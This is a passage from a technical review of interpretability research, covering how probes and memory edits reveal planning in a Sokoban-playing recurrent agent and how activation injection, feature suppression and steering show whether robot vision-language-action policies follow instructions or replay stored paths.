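Decoding every square at once gives a map of arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded these maps at successive ticks to see how the routes develop. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, as in bidirectional search, and several often grew at the same time.

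Sometimes the agent appeared to reject a route. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going straight down a corridor to the nearest target. But a box in that corridor would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the following ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open.

These are selected examples, and people can easily read a story into a picture, as they did with saliency maps. Two measurements make this interpretation more credible. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded arrows became steadily better predictions of what it later did. They also built levels in which the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box and target at its far end. If the agent searches backward from the far end, longer corridors should require more time. To solve at least half the levels,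 the agent needed no extra steps with the shortest corridors and three with the longest.

The agent's replanning was less reliable when the board changed during an episode. In the published examples, it found a new route whenever a new wall blocked the old one. But when the researchers removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the longer one. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

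### Making the agent take the longer route

The most important experiment tested whether the arrows influence the agent's moves. A probe has one direction in activation space for each answer, such as "left" or "never". To write an answer into the agent's memory, Bush and colleagues added that direction to the memory of a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square and $w_k$ is the probe's direction for answer *k*.

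They designed levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to walk to the area with the boxes, and in the other, it had to push a box to its target. The unedited agent took the short route. The edit added "never" to squares on the short route at every step. It also added the appropriate direction to the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it.

An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a random control, the researchers used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar norm. Each figure is an average over five probes and 200 levels.

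| Layer edited | Agent takes long route, trained probe | Same, random probe | Box takes long route, trained probe | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. One likely reason is that the control edits the same squares as the real intervention, and almost any disturbance along the short route might make that route less attractive. The effect of the vector's content is therefore the difference between the columns, which is large in most cases but only about 25 points for boxes in layer 1. The random vectors' results also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points between probes.

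Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rates, especially when the agent was choosing where to walk. Much of the effect therefore comes from blocking the short route, after which the agent has to find the rest of the long one itself. This is consistent with the agent planning, but the edits control it less than writing a complete plan into its memory would.

The edits made the agent play better in another set of 200 levels, where the obvious first push would again block a corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time. Bush and colleagues added an arrow for stepping into the corridor, an arrow for pushing the box out of the way, or both. At suitable layers and strengths, these edits let the agent solve many levels it would otherwise have failed. In layer 2, the stepping arrow worked well, but the box arrow did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box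 arrow worked much better than the stepping arrow.

### From arrows to circuits

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC agent slightly earlier in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024). They found that it sometimes walks in circles in difficult positions, which gives it extra time to compute before it commits to a push. They also trained probes for its future moves and changed those moves by editing its memory. The two studies agree that information about future moves is present in the network and affects behavior, although they share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

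Their later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examines the weights that produce the plans. It identifies channels in the agent's memory that each stand for pushing a box in a particular direction. Some of the network's convolutional weights copy activity in these channels from one square to the next, which extends a route forward from a box or backward from a target. At an obstacle, the activity becomes negative. The same weights carry the negative values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

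The arrows decoded by the probes show that a route grew and then changed, but many different computations could produce that sequence. A description of the weights specifies which computation produces it, and so predicts what should happen if a researcher changes a particular weight.

### Why the Sokoban claim is stronger

Bush and colleagues predicted that their edits would make the agent solve a level by the longer route, which the unedited agent does not do. An edit that only damaged the network would more often leave the level unsolved. General damage is an even less plausible explanation for the corridor levels, where the edits led the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed. The tunnel story, by contrast, came with no prediction about where the ball would go if the tunnel moved, so almost any pattern of play was compatible with it.

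The interventions show that the stored routes affect behavior, but the evidence is weaker that the agent evaluates routes by predicting their consequences, which is also part of the definition of planning. That evidence consists mostly of decoded examples and the corridor timings. A researcher could test the claim by writing a route to a dead end into the agent's memory. An agent that evaluates its plans should reject this route, at least if the researcher stops editing the memory after a few ticks, while one that only follows stored arrows should get stuck.

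These interventions also test only whether changing the stored routes is enough to redirect the agent. Projecting the probes' directions out of the memory would test whether the agent needs those routes to play well.

The main results come from one trained agent, and the five repetitions vary only the probe. Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs, rotated and reflected, so it does not provide 200 independent tests. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents of other sizes and in a different type of network, and preliminary results from a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents learn to plan in general. Sokoban is an unusually favorable case because the agent sees the whole board, nothing happens at random, and the network's memory has the same grid layout as the game. Researchers could not look for a route in the same way in a robot policy,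 which has no such grid.

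## Does a robot policy follow the task or repeat a path?

To test whether a robot policy follows the task or repeats a path, researchers can replace its activations wholesale and watch where the arm goes. Grant and colleagues did this in the largest study of its kind, with more than 420,000 rollouts of five VLAs and of ACT, which takes no language input. They wanted to explain a weakness found in robustness tests. When objects are moved in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%, although the instruction stays the same.

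The two rival claims are that a policy locates the requested object and that it runs a "coordinate-bound motor program", a stored movement to the object's position during training.

Steering a single feature can't show whether the feature represents the alphabet soup or the soup's usual location. The soup stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration, so any feature that is active when the arm reaches for the soup is also active when the arm reaches for that place. If amplifying the feature sends the arm there, the result is consistent with both interpretations.

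### One injected episode

Grant and colleagues write activation injection as

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)}\leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)},\qquad \ell\in\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$$

Here *A* is the recorded source run, *B* is the run in progress, *t* is the time step and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$ is the set of layers to overwrite. Suppose the source task is to put the alphabet soup in the basket, and the new task is to do the same with the ketchup. An episode with π0.5 then goes like this:

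1. π0.5 completes the soup task, and the researchers save the output of the last two layers of its action expert for all 50 actions in each chunk.
2. They set up the ketchup scene and give the ketchup instruction.
3. π0.5 processes the new images and instruction as usual, up to the last two layers.
4. The hook overwrites those two layers with the values saved at the same step of the soup run.
5. The arm moves, the cameras record the result, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

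If the new episode outlasts the recording, the injection stops and the policy continues on its own. This happened in fewer than 5% of episodes.

Because this injection acts so near the output, the new scene can hardly affect the motion, whichever claim is true.

The choice of tasks is another weakness. Grant and colleagues report 1,614 injected episodes from LIBERO-Goal, apparently most of the 1,968 in their main result for π0.5. All ten tasks in that suite share one layout, so an arm that retraces the old path also reaches the right object. These episodes show that the injected activations override the instruction, but not whether they direct the arm to an object or to a place.

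### Measuring which task the arm follows

The *override rate* compares the injected run's action with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks. With cos for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point the same way,

$$\Delta_t=\cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^{A}\big)-\cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^{B}\big)$$

$$\text{override rate}=\Pr\big[\Delta_t>\tau\;\big|\;|\Delta_t|>\tau\big],\qquad \tau=0.05$$

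If a step's similarity is 0.90 to the source task and 0.30 to the instructed task, $\Delta_t$ is 0.60 and the step counts as following the source. If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.60, $\Delta_t$ is 0.02, which is within the *tie band* of ±0.05, so the override rate excludes the step. The *tie-inclusive* rate is the share of all steps with $\Delta_t>0$. Both rates are defined over steps, but Grant and colleagues state their results and margins of error in episodes.

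| Policy | Episodes | Override rate | Tie-inclusive rate | Share of ties | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | – | – | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The injection had a similar effect on the success rates of all five policies, and none completed the instructed task more than 5% of the time. But GR00T and SmolVLA followed the injected task only about half the time, which is close to chance.

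SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two different experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and the arm typically reached for the wrong place. The rate was 25.6% for injections into its vision-language backbone, where the arm typically stalled. GR00T's override rate was 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal, 52.2% on LIBERO-Object and 33.3% on the long tasks.

### How much the result depends on the measure

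GR00T's rate falls to 6.7% when measured by hand velocity with ties included. Ties made up only 5.6% of those 180 episodes, too few to explain the drop. By this measure, GR00T's hand usually moved more like it would in the instructed task, even though it never completed that task.

For X-VLA, the tie-inclusive rate of 39.5% (52.8% by hand velocity) may understate how often the policy follows the source. Of the 40% of cases outside the tie band, 99.8% followed the source. These make up about 39.9% of all cases, so almost none of the ties can have counted as following the source. Some may be exact ties, which the rule $\Delta_t>0$ counts as not following the source. Grant and colleagues included X-VLA's 99.8% beside π0.5's figure in the abstract of an earlier draft, but omitted it from the latest version's abstract.

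π0.5's rate hardly depends on ties, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the arm retraced a path. In another test, Grant and colleagues injected the recorded activations in shuffled order. An arm driven this way can't retrace the original path, yet 47 of 54 episodes still counted as following the source, compared with all 54 in the correct order. The override rate therefore largely measures whether the arm makes the source task's kinds of movement.

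Dynamic time warping gives better evidence of retracing because it compares whole paths. With the activations in order, π0.5's path was closer to the source path in 90.7% of 270 LIBERO-Goal episodes and 86.4% of 44 LIBERO-Spatial episodes.

### What the instruction contributes

Grant and colleagues argue that the scene determines how the robot moves and that language matters only when the scene leaves the task unclear. To test this, they gave each policy a blank instruction. The table shows success with the correct instruction and then with the blank one.

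| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | – | 83.0% → 67.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – | – | – |

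Removing the instruction made all four policies with results on both LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal do far worse on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task. That supports the argument, but only as a tendency. π0.5 lost almost 60 points even on LIBERO-Object, and SmolVLA never succeeded there without an instruction. On easy tasks from MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, a different trained version of SmolVLA lost only 3 points.

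A policy may fail on a blank instruction because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks information, so naming the wrong object is a better test. When the instruction named the wrong object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60–90% of episodes on LIBERO-Object, but in only 4–10% on LIBERO-Goal. GR00T did so in 50% and 0%, respectively.

Grant and colleagues also recorded activations from π0.5's backbone during runs with the correct instruction and injected them into runs with a blank one. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal and from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object. They present this as evidence that vision dominates, but it doesn't show that vision alone is enough. π0.5's image tokens attend to the instruction, so the recorded activations can carry the instruction too.

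The probes that identify the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy are also weaker evidence than they seem. The categories include blank instructions, negations and commands such as "Move slowly", which a probe could distinguish by length or wording. Probes identified the goal less accurately, reaching at most 76.4% in π0.5's backbone and 66.4% in its action expert.

The clearest evidence that language has a causal role comes from the experiment with filler instructions, in which a single direction restored π0.5's chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, against 6 for a random one. That edit was at layer 2 of the backbone. Layer 5 also worked, but layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot, so π0.5 seems to use the instruction early. The most effective kind of edit differed between policies:

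| Policy | Filler only | True instruction | Most effective edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 86 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the most effective edit replaced the activations at the instruction's positions with their averages under the true instruction. For the other models, the most effective edit added the average difference in activations between the two instructions at each position. Editing along a single direction never affected SmolVLA, and the edits had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone and action expert.

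From these results and SmolVLA's two injection experiments, Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone selects a goal and the expert produces the movement. But the edits don't show whether the backbone selects the bowl itself or a stored movement to the bowl's usual place. Either would complete the task while the bowl is there. Applying the edit after moving the bowl would distinguish these possibilities. The experiment also has no competing instruction, so it doesn't show whether the edit could override one.

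### The same injection on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues then trained π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using 335 human demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without any edit, it succeeded in 160 of 210 runs. For two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one, they injected each task's activations while the policy had the instruction for the other.

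| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight runs that didn't complete the toy task, the arm first reached for the toy and changed course only after failing to grip it. The controls make it very unlikely that a general disturbance explains the results.

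The researchers also moved the source object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and later opened it at the recorded destination. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order.

These 50 runs are weaker evidence about π0.5's normal behavior than they seem. The experiment also reused the source run's random noise, so the injected arm effectively replayed that run. It would have missed the moved object even if the unedited policy followed objects perfectly.

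The uninjected control is more informative. The unedited policy reached for the object in its new position when given the source task's instruction. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. This doesn't mean that the unedited policy tracks objects precisely. Moving an object by about a centimetre could be enough to make the injected grasp fail.

### What unedited policies do when an object moves

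*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested normal behavior more directly by recording where the gripper first closed. In five LIBERO-Object tasks, the study swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the six VLAs closed the gripper at the old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested object in 42.

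They then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT still went to the original task's target every time. π0.5 did so in only 36 of 200 episodes. In 157, it went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, though that object was now elsewhere. It closed on the requested object only twice.

This supports the idea of a stored place but contradicts Grant and colleagues' view that the object's name doesn't affect where π0.5 goes. They changed the name in 220 LIBERO-Object episodes and found no detectable difference in the hand's final position. But every task in that suite ends at the basket, so the final position reveals little about which object the arm went for first.

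To find out whether π0.5 also uses the object's current position, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. In one, image tokens read the instruction and action tokens then read the image tokens. In the other, action tokens read the instruction directly. They used a stricter count that excludes reaches to places where another task's target had stood in training:

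| Intervention | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |
| Both routes blocked | 4 of 200 |

Two competing influences explain the increase from 29 to 64 much better than a general disruption of the policy, which should have lowered the count after both cuts. On this explanation, the image draws the arm towards the object and the direct route draws it towards the old place. In the original scenes, both lead to the same place, and blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, so ordinary episodes would never have revealed the conflict.

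Zhang and colleagues also changed the balance between the two routes without retraining. π0.5 turns noise into a motion by following a predicted velocity *v*. They replaced it with

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the part of the velocity that depends on image tokens reading the object's name, and $v_d$ is the part that depends on the direct route. Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, the share of episodes in which the arm reached the object first rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

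So π0.5's behavior falls somewhere between following the task and repeating a path, and it also depends on how far the object has moved. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where the old position was left empty, the unedited policy reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20–30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. A policy repeating a fixed path would have missed most of the nearer objects too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings the arm to a familiar area, where the cameras can guide small corrections.

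### Three predictions and an open question

Grant and colleagues derive three predictions from their account:

1. Moving objects away from their training positions should make a policy fail, even with the same instruction.
2. Changing which task a policy does should require an edit to the pathway that selects the goal.
3. More varied training data should make a policy harder to override.

Benchmarks had already confirmed the first prediction, so it is a weak test. Zhang and colleagues' results support it for large displacements, but for small ones π0.5 often still reaches the object, though not always well enough to finish the task. The goal-restoring edits fit the second prediction. But on the physical arm, injecting into the action expert also made the robot carry out a different task from start to finish, so the second prediction can only concern the choice of a goal, which the policy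 then adapts to the scene.

It is still unclear whether the number of demonstrations affects whether a policy follows the task or repeats a path. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and each time the robot's behavior matched the injected task in all 54 episodes. They conclude that quantity alone doesn't matter. But the test overwrites the last two layers, which almost determines the action, so it would probably give the same result for any policy.

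They also leave open whether the movement aims at a fixed point in the robot's workspace or at a point relative to the rest of the scene, such as the table. They suggest shifting the entire simulated world to find out, but did not try it. A third possibility is that the robot may only be repeating relative movements. In simulation, π0.5's actions are small displacements of the hand, so repeating them from the same starting pose leads to the same place without any representation of that place. A researcher could check this by starting the arm somewhere else, but the test would reveal more than the format of the robot's commands only if the injection were made into earlier layers.

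### Comparing the evidence on language

Wulff and Cangelosi's October 2026 study of language grounding, the link between words and what they refer to, found that reversing a direction word had a large effect on the predicted actions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This need not contradict Grant and colleagues, who treat language as secondary to vision, because they never tested direction words. In LIBERO's long tasks, such words distinguish, for example, a left plate from a right one when the scene alone leaves the task unclear. Both studies find that a blank instruction matters and that the name of an object often matters little.

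Wulff and Cangelosi point out that they ask whether changing the words changes a policy's computation, while Grant and colleagues ask whether the policy needs language to succeed. A policy can react internally to a word and still complete the same task. Wulff and Cangelosi describe the two studies as complementary and say that neither fully connects internal sensitivity to behavior.

Their evidence about where language affects the model is stronger for GR00T than for π0.5. To save computation, they estimated most effects with *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to approximate the results of activation patching. When they ran activation patching itself on some of the layers, its results had a correlation of 0.95 with the estimates for GR00T, but only 0.09 for π0.5. For direction words in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign in several layers. The finding that language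 enters GR00T mainly in the first third of its action module is therefore fairly secure, but the estimates for π0.5 are not.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran some of the rollouts that Wulff and Cangelosi call for. They kept the same LIBERO-Object scene but asked for a different visible object. GR00T N1.7 went for the original object in 96.5% of trials and the requested one in 1.3%. For π0.5, the figures were 86.5% and 13.0%, and on a physical robot they were 80.8% and 10.8%. Yet probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. This is consistent with Grant and colleagues' claim that a policy can encode an instruction without acting on it.

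This result is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their π0.5 usually stopped going for the original target when the request changed. The layout may explain part of the difference. Each LIBERO-Object target stands in one of two places in training, so an arm heading for the requested object's usual place will often find the original target there. That probably can't explain all of the 86.5%, and different trained versions of π0.5 may also behave differently.

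The two groups also disagree about attention. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stays on the tomato sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that this attention generally moves to the requested object in π0.5, but BBQ sauce was one of their exceptions, and their correction to the velocity didn't improve reaching for it either. A single accurate example can therefore still be misleading about the policy as a whole.

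## Single features in robot policies: suppressing, amplifying and steering

Overwriting a whole layer can show that the layer determines what the arm does, but not what any one part of it represents. Many claims about robot policies concern a single feature or direction, labeled with a term such as "slow" or "about to grasp". If editing the feature changes the robot's behavior, the feature has some influence, but this supports the label only if the behavior changes in the way we would expect from the label.

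### Directions named by words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took their names from the policy's own vocabulary. Each block of the language backbone contains a feed-forward layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The *value vectors* $w_i$ are fixed after training, and the weight $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the current input activates each one. A value vector has the same format as the activations from which a language model picks its next word, so a researcher can list the words it makes more likely. For one vector, these include "slow", "slowest" and "calmer". Häon and colleagues grouped vectors with related words and set their weights to a constant.

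They first tried this with OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. The hand moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" groups of value vectors than with "slow" ones. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one was tiny and in the wrong direction. Comparing two groups of real value vectors is a better control than comparing an edited run with an unedited one. But they report only how far the hand moved, not whether it finished the tasks, and erratic movement can also increase that distance.

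Groups related to "up" moved the hand by 0.098 on average when the vectors came from all layers, 0.086 when they came from the second half of the network, and 0.007 when they came from the first half. This suggests later layers matter more for this edit. The movement was measured along an axis labeled Y, but other work on LIBERO uses Z for vertical motion, so the hand may not have moved upward.

An experiment on a physical robot supports the label "low" better than the label "high". Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST, a Physical Intelligence policy that outputs actions as tokens, on 75 demonstrations of a UR5 arm putting a toy penguin in a basket. The demonstrators carried the penguin at low, medium or high heights but always used the same instruction. The researchers then amplified six "low" or six "high" vectors and ran ten rollouts for each set. Amplifying the "low" vectors produced the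 lowest paths, while amplifying six random vectors changed little. Amplifying the "high" vectors produced paths much like those with no edit, perhaps because the policy's usual path was already high.

The rollouts give some support to the name "low". But one of the six "low" vectors also has "high" among its top words, and another has both "medium" and "high", so these vectors may relate more to level in general than to "low" specifically.

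The speed test provides weaker evidence. At each step, the researchers computed the action under every edit but executed only the unedited one. The "slow" edit produced the smallest predicted movements, while those under "fast" were again similar to those with no edit. Because the edited actions never affected what the cameras recorded, the test measures only single steps. It can't show how fast the arm would have moved over a whole episode, or whether it would have stalled.

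### Features chosen from the arm's motion

Jin and colleagues began with the arm's movements instead of words. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the fewest points on the hand's path that straight lines can connect without straying too far from the real path. These are the key moments, about four to seven per rollout.
2. Group similar moments within each task, using the camera images, the robot's state and how far the episode has progressed. Keep the groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts.
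3. Score every active SAE feature by how its activity changes around those moments.
4. Set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, in new rollouts.

The score compares a feature's activity with three shapes: a brief peak, a step up and a step down. For a key moment at step *t*, the score for one shape is

$$s=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}q(\delta)\,z_{t+\delta}\Big)$$

where $z$ is the feature's activity and $q$ is the shape, shifted so that its values sum to zero. A feature with constant activity therefore scores zero, however strong it is, while one that switches on as the gripper closes scores well. The final ranking averages the best-matching shape's scores over rollouts and events.

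For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by their average activity near key moments and, separately, over the whole task. A fourth set contained random features that were active at least once and that no ranking had selected. They ran five rollouts per task for each feature. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5.

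| Where the feature is | Unedited success | Change at key moments | Activity near key moments | Activity over whole task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

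In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity clearly helps identify influential features. Suppressing the features with the highest average activity did far less damage than suppressing those selected by timing, so the damage doesn't depend only on how much activity the edit removes. Features selected by timing for one long task did about as much harm in another, so their influence isn't specific to an event in one task. Jin and colleagues also had a vision-language model label the events with phrases, but they used these labels only for inspection and consider the meaning of individual features unclear.

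π0.5 depends on its backbone, although zeroing one feature there made almost no difference. Zeroing 16 random features at once in the first layer lowered success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%, while doing the same in layer 16 changed success by less than one point. The information may be spread over many features, so that the others make up for the loss of any one. The action expert reads from the backbone at every layer, so an edit in a late layer also has fewer chances to affect the motion.

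The action expert collapsed under all three rankings, so we can't tell from these results which ranking is best. The random features were mostly harmless, but averaging them obscures large differences. In layer 17, one of the three lowered success by 23.4 points, and the other two didn't lower it. Jin and colleagues conclude that the action expert is broadly sensitive, not that these features correspond to particular events.

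The same sensitivity appeared when the researchers trained two more SAEs for layer 17 from different random seeds. They tested the top features of all three SAEs on 100 new combinations of task and starting state, and average success fell by 67.0 to 88.7 points, compared with 69.4 points originally. However, any two of these SAEs shared at most two of their top five features. The finding that some features in this layer are essential is therefore better supported than any claim about a particular feature.

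### Lifting a bowl higher

As Jin and colleagues weakened the suppression in the action expert, success rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range of strengths. Amplifying a feature can also change how the arm moves without causing failures, as it did for the two features that raised a bowl by 6 to 7 cm.

Jin and colleagues found those two features by scaling six features in each of two tasks, three from their rankings and three chosen at random. The feature that worked in the LIBERO-Spatial task came from a ranking, but the one that worked in the LIBERO-Goal task was chosen at random, so the rankings weren't necessary for finding a feature that affects lift. Picking the best of six features after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the effect.

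A later test avoided this problem by choosing one ranked feature per task in advance, from newly trained SAEs, and testing each on 30 new starting states. Amplifying one of these, the stove feature, to one and a half times its normal strength raised the bowl by 0.9 cm (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5 cm). It also raised the bowl 2.2 cm more than amplifying a random feature did. In the other task, putting a milk carton in a basket, amplifying the chosen feature raised the carton compared with no edit, but no more than amplifying a random feature did.

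This is fair evidence that the stove feature can adjust the height of a lift. It doesn't justify calling the feature a "lift the bowl" feature, because the feature failed the test with an unrelated instruction. π0.5 still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 unedited rollouts under that instruction, so there was some lifting for the edit to increase.

### Red and yellow chips

Jin and colleagues also trained π0.5 to move a physical arm towards either red or yellow chips, as instructed. They varied the chips' positions so that repeating one path would not work. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand further from the named chips, and stronger suppression had a larger effect. Results from earlier layers were noisier. They limited the strength of the edits because strong ones might have caused large, dangerous movements.

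These results show that editing a feature changes the robot's behavior, but they don't support giving the feature a name such as "red". A hand may stop further from the red chips because the policy has lost track of the color, or only because the hand moves badly. An edit that sent the hand to the yellow chips when the instruction named the red ones would be much more convincing. Jin and colleagues leave that kind of control to future work.

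In the same setup, they tried the value-vector method of Häon and colleagues, with six vectors for each color and ten rollouts per condition. Naming the color in the instruction worked better than using the color vectors, which didn't reliably move the arm towards their color and gave results that overlapped with those of random vectors.

### Hovering over the soup

The most distinctive behavior from a single feature appears in the work of Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They distinguish *general* features, which are active during the same kind of event in many episodes, from *memorized* features, which are active in only a few episodes or one scene. To sort thousands of features, they used four statistics:

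- the share of episodes in which the feature is active
- how many times it switches on per episode
- how long it stays on, relative to the length of the episode
- how strong its activity gets

They labeled 30 features by hand and fitted a classifier to the statistics. In layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, it classified 32 of 2,044 features as general for the version trained on LIBERO, and 104 of 2,046 for the version trained on DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings. These counts are probably too low. For example, one feature was active at the start of 73% of episodes, apparently whenever the arm was in its home position, but it was classified as memorized because it switched on only once per episode.

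*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics and further divides general features into *reactive* ones, which describe the current situation, and *predictive* ones, which give evidence about later states or actions. Both labels still need testing in rollouts.

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two general features from layer 5 of the backbone. From the tenth step on, they added a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token position. They tested each feature on three tasks:

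- One feature is normally active when the hand is above an object, just before the grasp. With this feature added, the arm approached the right object and hovered over it without picking it up.
- The other is normally active while the arm carries an object, especially near the destination. With this feature added, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In the alphabet soup task, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

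The two edits caused different failures, and each failure fits what the feature seemed to represent. This supports the features' names better than a drop in success alone would. The second feature sent the arm to a plate in some tasks and a basket in another, so it can't be a command to go to one fixed place. It could still trigger whatever movement the policy has stored for the current task, since the plates and baskets were presumably in familiar positions.

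However, Swann and colleagues give only examples from these tests, with no success rates, and they didn't compare the hovering with the effect of a random direction of the same size. They also found that many features with clear activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered, so the two successful features may be unusual.

These results need not conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that single features in π0.5's backbone hardly matter. Zeroing a feature removes only what it currently contributes, while steering can add far more than the network would normally produce.

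The same steering strength can also have very different effects depending on the layer. When Swann and colleagues steered with random features at one large strength, edits in the first layer of the action expert moved the hand most, and edits in later ones moved it less. Edits in the backbone's last layer, whose output π0.5 discards, didn't move it at all.

### Why a fixed push overshoots

Choosing the right strength is difficult because the policy's state keeps changing. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adjust the edit at every forward pass. The methods differ in how the size of the edit depends on the current activations:

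| Study | Edit | How its size changes |
|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | Sets the weights of value vectors to a constant | Larger when the weights are far from the constant |
| Jin and colleagues | Multiplies a feature's activity | Larger when the feature is more active, zero when it is inactive |
| Swann and colleagues | Adds a fixed multiple of a feature's direction | Always the same |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Adds just enough to bring a probe's reading into a target range | Zero when the reading is already in range |

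Buurmeijer and colleagues first fit a linear probe, which they call an observer, to a quantity such as the height of the hand. Its reading is

$$\hat\xi=w^{\top}x+b$$

where *x* is the average of a layer's activations over all tokens. If the reading should be between $\xi_{\min}$ and $\xi_{\max}$, the smallest edit that achieves this is

$$u=\begin{cases}(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } \hat\xi<\xi_{\min}\\(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } \hat\xi>\xi_{\max}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

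Adding *u* to the activations changes the reading by $w^{\top}u$, which is exactly the distance to the nearest end of the range.

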